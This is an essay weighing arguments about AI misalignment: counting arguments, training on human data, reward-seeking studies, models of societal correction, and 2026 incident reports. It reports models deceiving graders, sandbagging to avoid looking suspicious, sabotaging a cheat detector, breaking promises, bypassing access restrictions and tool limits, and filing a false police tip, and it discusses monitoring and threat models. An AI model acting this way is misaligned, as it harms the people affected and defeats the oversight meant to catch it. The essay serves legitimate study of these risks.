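A solution can occupy a large volume of parameter space and still perform poorly on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 images in a collection of handwritten digits also fits a sample of 600 of them, and it recognises new digits much better than a network trained on the sample alone. But it occupied far less volume when the researchers measured volume using only the sample. Gradient descent on the sample therefore finds the larger region, where networks are worse at recognising new digits.

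More data shrinks nearly all the regions, but the large, poor ones shrink faster, so the good ones eventually become relatively large. Fan and colleagues still found that poisoned networks occupied less volume than ordinary ones. Volume therefore favours ordinary networks over those that learn deliberate errors, but it can also favour a crude solution over a better one when the data are insufficient to distinguish them.

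In another case, the stranger solution takes up more parameter volume. Huang and colleagues trained networks on red and blue points that a simple circle could separate. The networks found the circle when the gap between the colours was wide. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the circle still separated the colours, but it passed so close to the points that a small change in the parameters would misclassify many of them. The networks instead learned irregular boundaries that picked out individual red points.

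### What a test score leaves out

Overfitting is easy to detect because an overfitted network gives wrong answers on new examples, whereas a schemer might answer them all correctly. Byrnes argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, almost any goal is compatible with good performance in training, because the best way to pursue it is to behave well until the AI is free to do otherwise. If so, high scores on new test questions are no evidence against scheming, provided the AI still thinks it is being watched.

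Even without deception, a network can learn the wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, not to collect the coin. The commenter who raised this case found it encouraging, because moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. But to make that fix, somebody had to notice that going right had always coincided with getting the coin, and by definition nobody has noticed such a coincidence behind an unconsidered outcome.

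Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's goal is a convenient description of its behaviour, not something hidden behind it. They conclude that goals aren't basic enough for even Huemer's restricted principle of indifference to apply to them. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considers enough plans, they expect it to choose something absurd, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in its training would make that the highest-scoring plan.

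This is a good reason to doubt that every system with an internal objective will scheme. It is less reassuring about bad outcomes in general, since patients who need surgery would still not get it. One reader of the essay agreed that the counting arguments were weak but thought that training could reward deception by mistake, for instance if human raters preferred convincing lies. That worry is about what training selects for, so it doesn't depend on how many possible schemers there are.

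### From networks to futures

The addition example shows that it is wrong to give every possible function equal weight, and there is no better reason to give every possible future equal weight. Gyges extends the criticism to arguments that count the ways things could go wrong, and argues that having many bad possibilities is a fundamental problem only if people choose at random and no structure could help them find a good one. But structure can also favour bad results. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on a small sample, the structure of parameter space led gradient descent to the worse solution.

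Carlsmith gives an example of how quickly training can overcome a large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training update eliminates half of the remaining schemer-like goals and none of the others, the numbers are equal after 100 updates, and developers can easily run that many. This works only if updates eliminate schemer-like goals at a higher rate than the others. If schemers and non-schemers get the same reward, each update eliminates the same fraction of both, and the ratio stays at 2¹⁰⁰ to one however many updates developers run.

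In the addition task, every training example includes the correct sum, so training penalises tables that get it wrong. Nobody has a comparable set of correctly labelled futures. Markets select for what people buy and elections for what voters support, and both can favour good outcomes or bad ones. Networks are also most reliable on new examples that resemble their training examples, whereas a future that no forecaster thought of may be unlike anything people have learned to handle. A forecaster who thinks the catch-all is 99 per cent bad only because good futures are rare should give up that figure, but the success of neural networks is no reason to replace it with 1 per cent.

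## Whether training on human data makes good outcomes more likely

In 2023, a year before his essay with Belrose, Quintin Pope argued more directly against counting possible minds. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that the space of minds is like a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, and that people are like cars of the same make in slightly different colours. Pope, who put the chance of AI doom at around 5 per cent, replied that developers can reach only a thin part of that sphere, and that human brains lie in much the same part. If he is right, future AI systems will start out with motives much closer to human ones than those of randomly chosen minds would be.

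### A thin region of a very large space

Pope begins with how real data are arranged in high-dimensional spaces. A photograph with a million pixels is one point in a million-dimensional space. Nearly all other points in that space look like static, and the photographs lie along thin, twisted strands. A strand's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A wire coiled up in a room occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

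Pope expects buildable minds to lie on a strand like this. Few learning methods work well, and the researchers who found them were mostly not trying to copy the brain. Their systems still resemble the brain as he pictures it, learning mainly by predicting their input, with a smaller amount of reinforcement. The data narrow the range further, because most of the text comes from people, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope thinks little is left to vary once developers have fixed the method and the data.

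For this last step he cites an experiment on networks with about 30 million parameters. The researchers trained a network, recorded its parameters during training, and found the directions in which they had moved most. Then they trained it again, letting the parameters move only along about 40 of those directions. It learned roughly as well as before, so 40 numbers were enough to specify the result. If you can distinguish ten positions along each direction, 40 directions allow 10^40 different networks, whereas 30 million allow 10^30,000,000.

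Pope notes that ordinary training, which adjusts every parameter, is much less restricted than the experiment that produced the figure of 40. The 40 directions also came from training on one task, and another task would have given different ones. The experiment therefore shows how little is left undetermined once somebody has chosen the data and the scoring, but it doesn't measure how far apart two AIs would be if their developers had scored them differently. Pope's description of the method is also out of date, because reinforcement learning was a small last step in making a language model in 2023 and developers have since expanded it greatly.

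A small region of possible minds can also contain none that would treat people well, because the region's size doesn't determine what share of them would.

Pope also argues that developers can most easily instil the behaviour that is most common in their training data. Yudkowsky often asks how anyone could get an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without wrecking the world. Pope replies that there are almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but a great many of people acting on human values, supervising machines and being helpful. The kind of AI people want should therefore be much easier to make than an AI whose only goal is copying strawberries. But the web also contains a great many examples of fraud, bullying and propaganda, and by the same reasoning those should be easy to instil too.

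### Knowing what people value

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, made a related argument later in 2023. Early writers on AI risk had worked hard to show how difficult it would be to tell a machine what people want. In a story Yudkowsky published in 2007, a person's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the person asks a wish-granting device to get her far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Every repair to the wish leaves another gap, because the wisher can't write down everything they care about.

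Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could identify that outcome as terrible from a description. On ordinary questions about what people would approve of, it did about as well as a person. He argued that the early writers had treated getting any usable, readable stand-in for human judgment as a major difficulty, and that developers had now got one as a by-product of predicting text. He wasn't claiming that anybody had made AI safe, or that those writers had expected a superintelligence to be confused about human wishes.

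Yudkowsky replied that his story had never been about what a machine could predict. He said a superintelligence would learn what people value, since it would need to know this to deal with them, and that the hard part is making that knowledge govern what the machine does. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of his at MIRI, had made the same point ten years earlier in an essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

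Barnett is right that a model's judgment is useful even if the model doesn't act on it, because developers can use one model to score another without first writing down a complete list of human values. But Soares's worry about learned scores then applies to the judging model's scores.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book, where they argue that training will not make an AI want what it knows people want. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and they drink diet cola even though they understand why the taste evolved. An AI might similarly end up wanting something that accompanied good behaviour in training but no longer does later. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain the odd preferences behind their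 argument about an AI's favourite things.

Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution could change only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and each person then had to acquire tastes and values from scratch. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it. Gradient descent adjusts the finished network itself, which does have concepts of honesty and harm. Pope explains Yudkowsky's example of ice cream by saying that people eat some, their brains register a reward, and they want more. The lesson he draws for AI is not to reward bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, especially when the scoring comes from a learned model whose exact workings nobody knows.

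This weakens the evolutionary argument considerably, but it isn't evidence that the two coincide in language models. Experiments now bear on that question more directly than any analogy does.

### Characters learned from text

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it proposed that AIs should enslave people, and it gave a bored user dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave them about 6 per cent of the time.

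One of their control experiments is more informative than the headline figure. They kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class, and the broad misconduct disappeared. So the misconduct depended on what the code implied about whoever was writing it, not just on the code being insecure.

Human data do seem to narrow the range of outcomes here, but toward bad ones. A random disturbance to a network produces nonsense, whereas this one produced a recognisable film-style villain with opinions about world domination. OpenAI researchers later examined models with the same problem and found an internal feature that largely controlled it. In ordinary text, that feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. They also found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore normal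 behaviour.

In 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a general account of such results, the persona selection model. In this account, the network learns during pretraining to continue text by all sorts of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Each training example is partly evidence about who the Assistant is. Secretly sabotaged code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on it shifts the Assistant toward malice.

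An Anthropic experiment from late 2025 fits this account. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in ways that had not been rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. People respond to context in a similar way, since bluffing at poker doesn't make them dishonest elsewhere.

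If a few bad examples can bring out a bad character in a model, a few good ones should have the opposite effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2026 by training models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). The models improved on several alignment tests beyond the training tasks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in fields it hadn't trained on and was more resistant to prompts that told it to play a hostile character.

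This is the clearest evidence for Pope's side, because here the narrowing is toward good outcomes. It also bears on Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. He worried about leaving one component off the list, but in these experiments developers rewarded some good traits and also improved behaviour they hadn't trained for. Good traits seem to go together in human text. But the effect may not be dependable. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on two other models, which they attributed to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

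*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment on how many different characters can come out of one pretrained model. Ziqian Zhong calls it mostly a toy project. He had a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, score each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the scores as the reward for training. He ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, yet no two runs ended up quite alike. One model professed love for the universe, another was a Party loyalist, a third produced hyphenated word salad, and one cheated by announcing that its answer deserved full marks. Before training, the model always denied having feelings. Afterwards many versions claimed to have them, though some of these would say yes to almost anything.

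Most of those characters are recognisably human inventions, so the text did limit what came out. It still allowed a great variety, and with no meaningful scoring rule, small accidents determined which character appeared. A model this small is a poor guide to large ones, but the result counts against the idea that fixing the method and the data leaves hardly anything to vary.

### What reward selects from

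Developers can shape a model's character with words. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post about which motives training favours, points out that the existing methods for directly shaping motives rely on ordinary language. Anthropic has a model write some of its own training examples and trains it on documents about the model, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification of how to behave. Reward is cruder because it is only a number attached to what the model did.

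Reinforcement learning can only work on behaviour that occurs during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a key usually works but the player should sometimes switch to a hammer. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on text hedged between the two tools much as their training text did. When they switched often enough for switching to be rewarded, reinforcement learning made them decisive and closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap between their reward and the best possible reward. When they rarely switched, it made things worse because it kept rewarding the key, which reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

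So the text a model learned from gives it a range of possible behaviors, and reward selects among them. This partly supports Pope's argument, because reinforcement can't produce in a single step a strategy that a pretrained model would never try. But a model can combine familiar steps into something no person has done, and training can remove rare good habits as easily as rare bad ones.

Reward also spreads traits that nobody scored. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe how. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

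Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*,

where *w* is the reward an answer gets, *z* is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and the program rewards only correctness. Confident answers are right 60 per cent of the time and hesitant ones 40 per cent. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the share of confident answers by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. If the pattern holds for ten rounds, more than 98 per cent of answers sound confident, including the wrong ones.

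In the study's toy model, traits that correlated with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively with it became less common, and the formula closely predicted both changes. A trait that appeared in no answer stayed at zero. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related pattern as "rich-get-richer", and the group focuses on what a model is like before heavy reinforcement learning begins. These patterns are a good practical reason to care about the human data, but they don't guarantee a good result, because deceit that happens to correlate with high scores will also spread.

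### Pleasing the grader

Models that pay attention to what the grader (the program that scores them) rewards tend to score highly, almost by definition. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it expects the grader to reward rather than on what its users or developers intend. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that follows people's intentions, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people wanted.

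In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed those preferences were. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts about trivial matters of programming style. In one version, the grader favours single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership favours double ones, and in the other the preferences are swapped. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each version and compared the code the copies wrote. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly favours, the model is following the grader's preferences.

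The researchers had to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one authority's preference at a time, and the models assumed that everybody else shared it. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the ones that served the grader and the leadership, but was less successful with the one that served users.

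They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the evidence that later versions favored the grader more was mixed.

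The more worrying test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This time the fake documents described what the grader and the leadership thought about honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
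|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's 87 per cent is close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9 per cent. The late model was honest when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. In one transcript, its reasoning included both that the leadership regarded broken commitments as a serious failure and that the model's answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It then went ahead with what it called "explicit deception".

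Here the model knew what its developers wanted and did something else, which is the gap between knowing and wanting that Yudkowsky describes. Pretraining may have made this behavior easier to learn, because human writing is full of people working out what an examiner wants to hear. But the behavior grew because of reinforcement learning, which moved the model away from what its developers intended. The result covers only unfinished versions of one model, mostly on coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so this kind of training evidently does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

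### Why variety may favour it

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that score well without it. It hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it was at the start.

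A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy succeeds raises its weight by 1 per cent. A habit suited to a single task starts out 1,000 times as common as a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If there is only one task, both succeed in every round and the ratio stays at 1,000 to one. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific habit succeeds in only ten rounds and grows by about 10 per cent, while the general strategy succeeds in all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up some 19 times as common as each task-specific habit.

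When a network learns the wrong lesson, developers normally add more varied examples until that lesson no longer scores well, but a competent reward-seeker does well on the new examples too. Still, the same arithmetic applies to any strategy that works on many tasks. "Do what the user meant" is one such strategy, and it would grow just as fast if the scores always matched what users meant. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It adds that methods such as telling a model when cheating is allowed can make well-meaning motives score nearly as high.

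Variety in the training tasks therefore narrows the range of outcomes toward general strategies, such as doing the work honestly or seeking reward. Whether the resulting strategy is good depends on how often the scoring differs from what the designers intended. Human data alone would give neither strategy an obvious advantage, because people's writing contains plenty of both. But each task on which cheating scores higher than honest work gives reward-seeking a small advantage, and these advantages compound over training.

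### What models do with their knowledge of the grader

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in other models. In one case that Anthropic documented, its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". As Barnett would expect, the model could evidently predict what a person would think of its conduct, and it used the prediction to avoid being caught.

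A pupil who has seen the exam paper might make a few mistakes on purpose for the same reason. So the case fits Pope's picture of machines that resemble people, though here the machine resembles a person who cheats.

A single transcript is weak evidence about a model's motives, and models don't always write down what they are responding to, so Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, the internal representations of tasks that were easy to cheat on differed from those of other tasks, and the difference grew over training. When the researchers altered this model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned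 less reward. Its knowledge of the grader therefore partly governed its behaviour, and Yudkowsky doubts that knowledge of human values will do the same.

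## What institutions and repeated correction can and cannot repair

Developers don't have to give an AI the right motives at the first attempt if people can see what went wrong and change it. Deliberate search, like human text, influences where outcomes land. A search can reach a target that a random draw would almost never hit. Engineers built aircraft, watched them fail and changed them, and animals with slightly better wings left more offspring. Both processes tried only a minute share of the possibilities, but both had a test that bad designs rarely passed. Each failure destroyed one aircraft or killed one animal, so there was always another attempt.

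*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses these examples to introduce the question of whether people could steer toward a mostly-great future. It considers two main routes. Most people with power might come to agree on what is good and work toward it, or they might keep disagreeing and trade with one another.

### Whether people would come to agree

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give this little weight as evidence that people will agree in the future. These things are useful for almost any purpose, and some of the agreement is conformity. In 1890, for example, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little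 moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot will still be close after 10 metres, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles.

Moral progress is not much better evidence. People whose values come from recent history will naturally think history has been moving in the right direction. Yudkowsky made the same point to Hanson about evolution. Much of this progress also came from wronged people who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers could also design digital servants that never complain, whether or not their servitude is bad.

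Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause a lot of moral disagreement. But people could choose AI advisers that broadly share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers today. Great wealth might make people more generous once they have bought everything they want for themselves, but the evidence for this so far is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that amount.

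The essay's main argument against expecting agreement is a dilemma. If there is an objectively correct morality, it will probably seem strange to most people, and they may choose not to act on it or avoid learning about it. If there isn't one, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same detailed view. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

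That much detail matters only if the target is extremely narrow. Two utilitarians who disagree about the ideal brain would both welcome an end to hunger and chronic pain. Rough agreement like this could prevent many futures worse than today's world, even if it didn't achieve most of the possible value.

### Trade among people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people with different moral views could make bargains that give each side most of what it wants. A multimillionaire who loves Roman coins showing Julius Caesar could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most of the other owners would rather have the money. Similarly, suppose most people would be content with a happy, free society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as many flourishing lives as possible. The majority could take this galaxy and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both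 groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. Superintelligent AI might make such bargains easier to find and might make unbreakable contracts possible.

This bargain works because the two groups want different things. If both wanted every galaxy for different purposes, they would have little to trade unless one use could satisfy both, such as a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods agree that worship matters most, but each may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other.

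Groups that can't gain from trade get roughly what their own resources allow. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people who always want more resources, whether for selfish or unselfish ends, as they are in the whole population. If one person in 100 is an altruist and all altruists hold the correct view, they would be about a tenth of the people competing for distant galaxies. On a linear view, they might then secure around a tenth of the possible value. The factor of ten is only a rough guess, and altruists today disagree widely.

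Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value. Trade can also fail when power is concentrated, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the right view. Or a majority could ban what a minority values most.

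Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that self-interest could make the future staggeringly better than the present, even if nobody aims at a good future, but they doubt that it would come near the best. Humanity has become far richer over the past few centuries, although very few people were trying to enrich the world as a whole. But people improving their own lives have no particular reason to create other good lives, and they might create bad ones if that benefits them.

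MacAskill has changed his own estimate because of arguments like these. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised the figure to nearly 10 per cent, and after more analysis settled on 5 to 10 per cent. This is an average, so 5 per cent could mean a one-in-twenty chance of the best future, or a future certain to be worth a twentieth of it. He raised the figure because he had become more hopeful that people could steer toward the target, not because he had found it to be wider, but he still didn't expect them to succeed.

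### An illustration with ten drifting features

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe moral reflection as a partly random walk. The same idea, applied to a whole society with invented numbers, can show how much correction helps. Suppose a good future needs ten independent features, each starting exactly on target. At each of 100 steps, every feature moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the moves are smaller than 1. The future is good if all ten features end within 3 of their targets.

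Without correction, the moves accumulate. After 100 steps the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10, and each feature has about a 24 per cent chance of being within 3 of its target. The chance that all ten features are that close is 0.236¹⁰, or about 5 in 10 million.

Now suppose that people remove a fifth of the existing error at each step. An error *e* becomes 0.8*e* plus the new random move. The variance *v*, which is the square of the standard deviation, settles where

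*v* = 0.64*v* + 1,

which makes it about 2.78. The standard deviation is then 1.67 instead of 10. Each feature has a 93 per cent chance of ending close enough, and all ten do so about 47 per cent of the time. The target is exactly as narrow as before. Nobody had to predict where the drift would lead, and nobody had to remove an error completely.

In the next version of the model, a feature that ever strays more than 5 from its target stays off target permanently, as it might after extinction or the start of an unbreakable dictatorship. Without this rule, a feature is that far away only about 0.3 per cent of the time, but ten features over 100 steps have many chances to cross the limit. The overall chance of success therefore falls from 47 per cent to about 9 per cent.

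| What people do | One feature ends on target | All ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nothing | 24% | 5 in 10 million |
| Remove a fifth of the error at each step | 93% | 47% |
| Remove a fifth, with no return from beyond 5 | 79% | 9% |
| Remove half of the error at each step | 99% | 91% |
| Remove half, with no return from beyond 5 | 99% | 90% |
| Remove a fifth, but aim 2 away from the true target | 72% | 4% |
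| Remove a fifth for 50 steps, then nothing | 32% | 1 in 90,000 |

The boundary does hardly any harm when correction is fast, because a society that halves its errors at every step seldom gets near it, but it does a lot when correction is slow. The size of the moves also matters. If they were twice as large and people still removed a fifth of the error, the chance of success without a boundary would fall from 47 per cent to 1 per cent. This is one reason to worry about AI speeding up change while institutions keep working at their old pace.

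In the model, moves are as likely to go one way as the other, whereas a real AI with the wrong goal, or an industry with the wrong incentives, would keep pushing in the same direction. The ten features would also affect one another in a real society, so a failure in one could spread, or a strong institution could protect several at once.

### What correction depends on

People can't correct an error they don't see. A famine or a plane crash is obvious, but a society that mistreats digital minds might hear no complaints and think it was doing well. If the factors that make up value multiply, as in the product model, one such unseen flaw could cancel most of what the society had got right.

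Correction also requires that people can undo the error. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about early lock-in, in which the most important decisions become permanent before anyone can bring about a mostly-great future. Better moral understanding a century later would then come too late to help.

Even a reversible error can grow if people respond to old information. Suppose that, at each step, people in the drift model subtract a fifth of the error as it stood eight steps earlier. They keep correcting after the error has gone, which creates an error in the opposite direction, and they respond late to that one too, so the swings grow. A thermostat with a badly delayed thermometer can make a room alternate between too hot and too cold in the same way.

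The signal that people respond to has to track what matters. Suppose they misjudge each target by 4. If they remove a fifth of the apparent error at each step, their success rate is about 2 in a million, which is still better than doing nothing. If they remove half of it, the rate falls to about 7 in 100 million, which is worse than doing nothing. A company that measures how long people use its product, and works hard to increase that time, may be in this position if more use doesn't make its customers better off.

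The people making corrections also have to keep the power to make them. In the last row of the table, they do everything right for half the period and then lose control, and the result is almost as bad as if they had never made any corrections. They could lose control to a dictator, an AI, or competition. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future of the last kind, in which evolutionary forces determine what happens even though nearly everyone holds the same moral view and would prefer something else.

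### One try or many

Yudkowsky accepts part of the case for correction. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI hosts on its website, he writes that people can solve quite difficult problems when they get lots of tries. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, they would find out which ideas for aligning a superintelligence work. He also doesn't ask for great precision, and would accept a powerful AI that did some vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

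His pessimism comes from what he calls the "first critical try". Once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to learn from it. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and people survive their failures, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the first failure is final.

Developers can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in stronger ones. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does. Researchers could try to provoke later problems early, in a laboratory, but to be safe they would have to predict every dangerous one, and by definition nobody has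 predicted an unconsidered outcome.

A mild version of Yudkowsky's example has already appeared in a system that hasn't killed anyone. Claude Mythos submitted a worse solution than the one it had because a perfect score might look suspicious. Yudkowsky expected this kind of deception at the level of superintelligence. It has appeared early enough for researchers to study, which is better than he expected. By his reasoning, however, about half the problems would still be ahead.

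He also doubts that a careful developer could just wait. He expects five other developers to become able to destroy the world about two years after the leading developer does, and stopping at a weak, safe system would not prevent that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to get many chances to correct mistakes with AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to go slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anybody trusts it with important ones, so people would discover early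 if it followed orders in an absurdly literal way.

They would also rather limit what an AI can do than depend on its motives. Their tools include audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, many of which engineers already use with other machinery. For problems nobody can foresee, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm.

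This is a good description of how a cautious hospital or bank buys software, but it has two weaknesses as an answer to Yudkowsky. A trial on unimportant work reveals little if the system behaves differently when more is at stake, as a scheming system would. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a system that does damage while its developer is still testing it. Yudkowsky's argument, however, doesn't establish that one system will go from harmless to unstoppable before people can react. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually and at several companies at once, there may be many serious failures short of the final one. Developers had some small failures in 2026, and the records of how they handled them are more informative than either side's general picture.

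### How long errors went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, included a police tip form. The model filled it in as a possible witness and said it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions covered only mistakes it had foreseen. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

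The tip did little harm, mainly through luck. The notification email went to a spam folder, and the police never investigated. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their page-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified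 the agencies, briefed the White House, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

That last step is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Anthropic still had full control of the models' access, and it gave up a useful way of testing them. But it acted only after checking the right logs. An error that did more damage in its first 72 days, or that a model had carefully hidden, would have been much harder to correct.

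A search for past incidents can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests of hacking ability in which models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan mistakenly left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and so discovered a fourth incident, from January.

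It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No human staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, so at this scale correction depends partly on the systems that need correcting. A reviewing model that shares the blind spots of the model under review could miss the same error millions of times.

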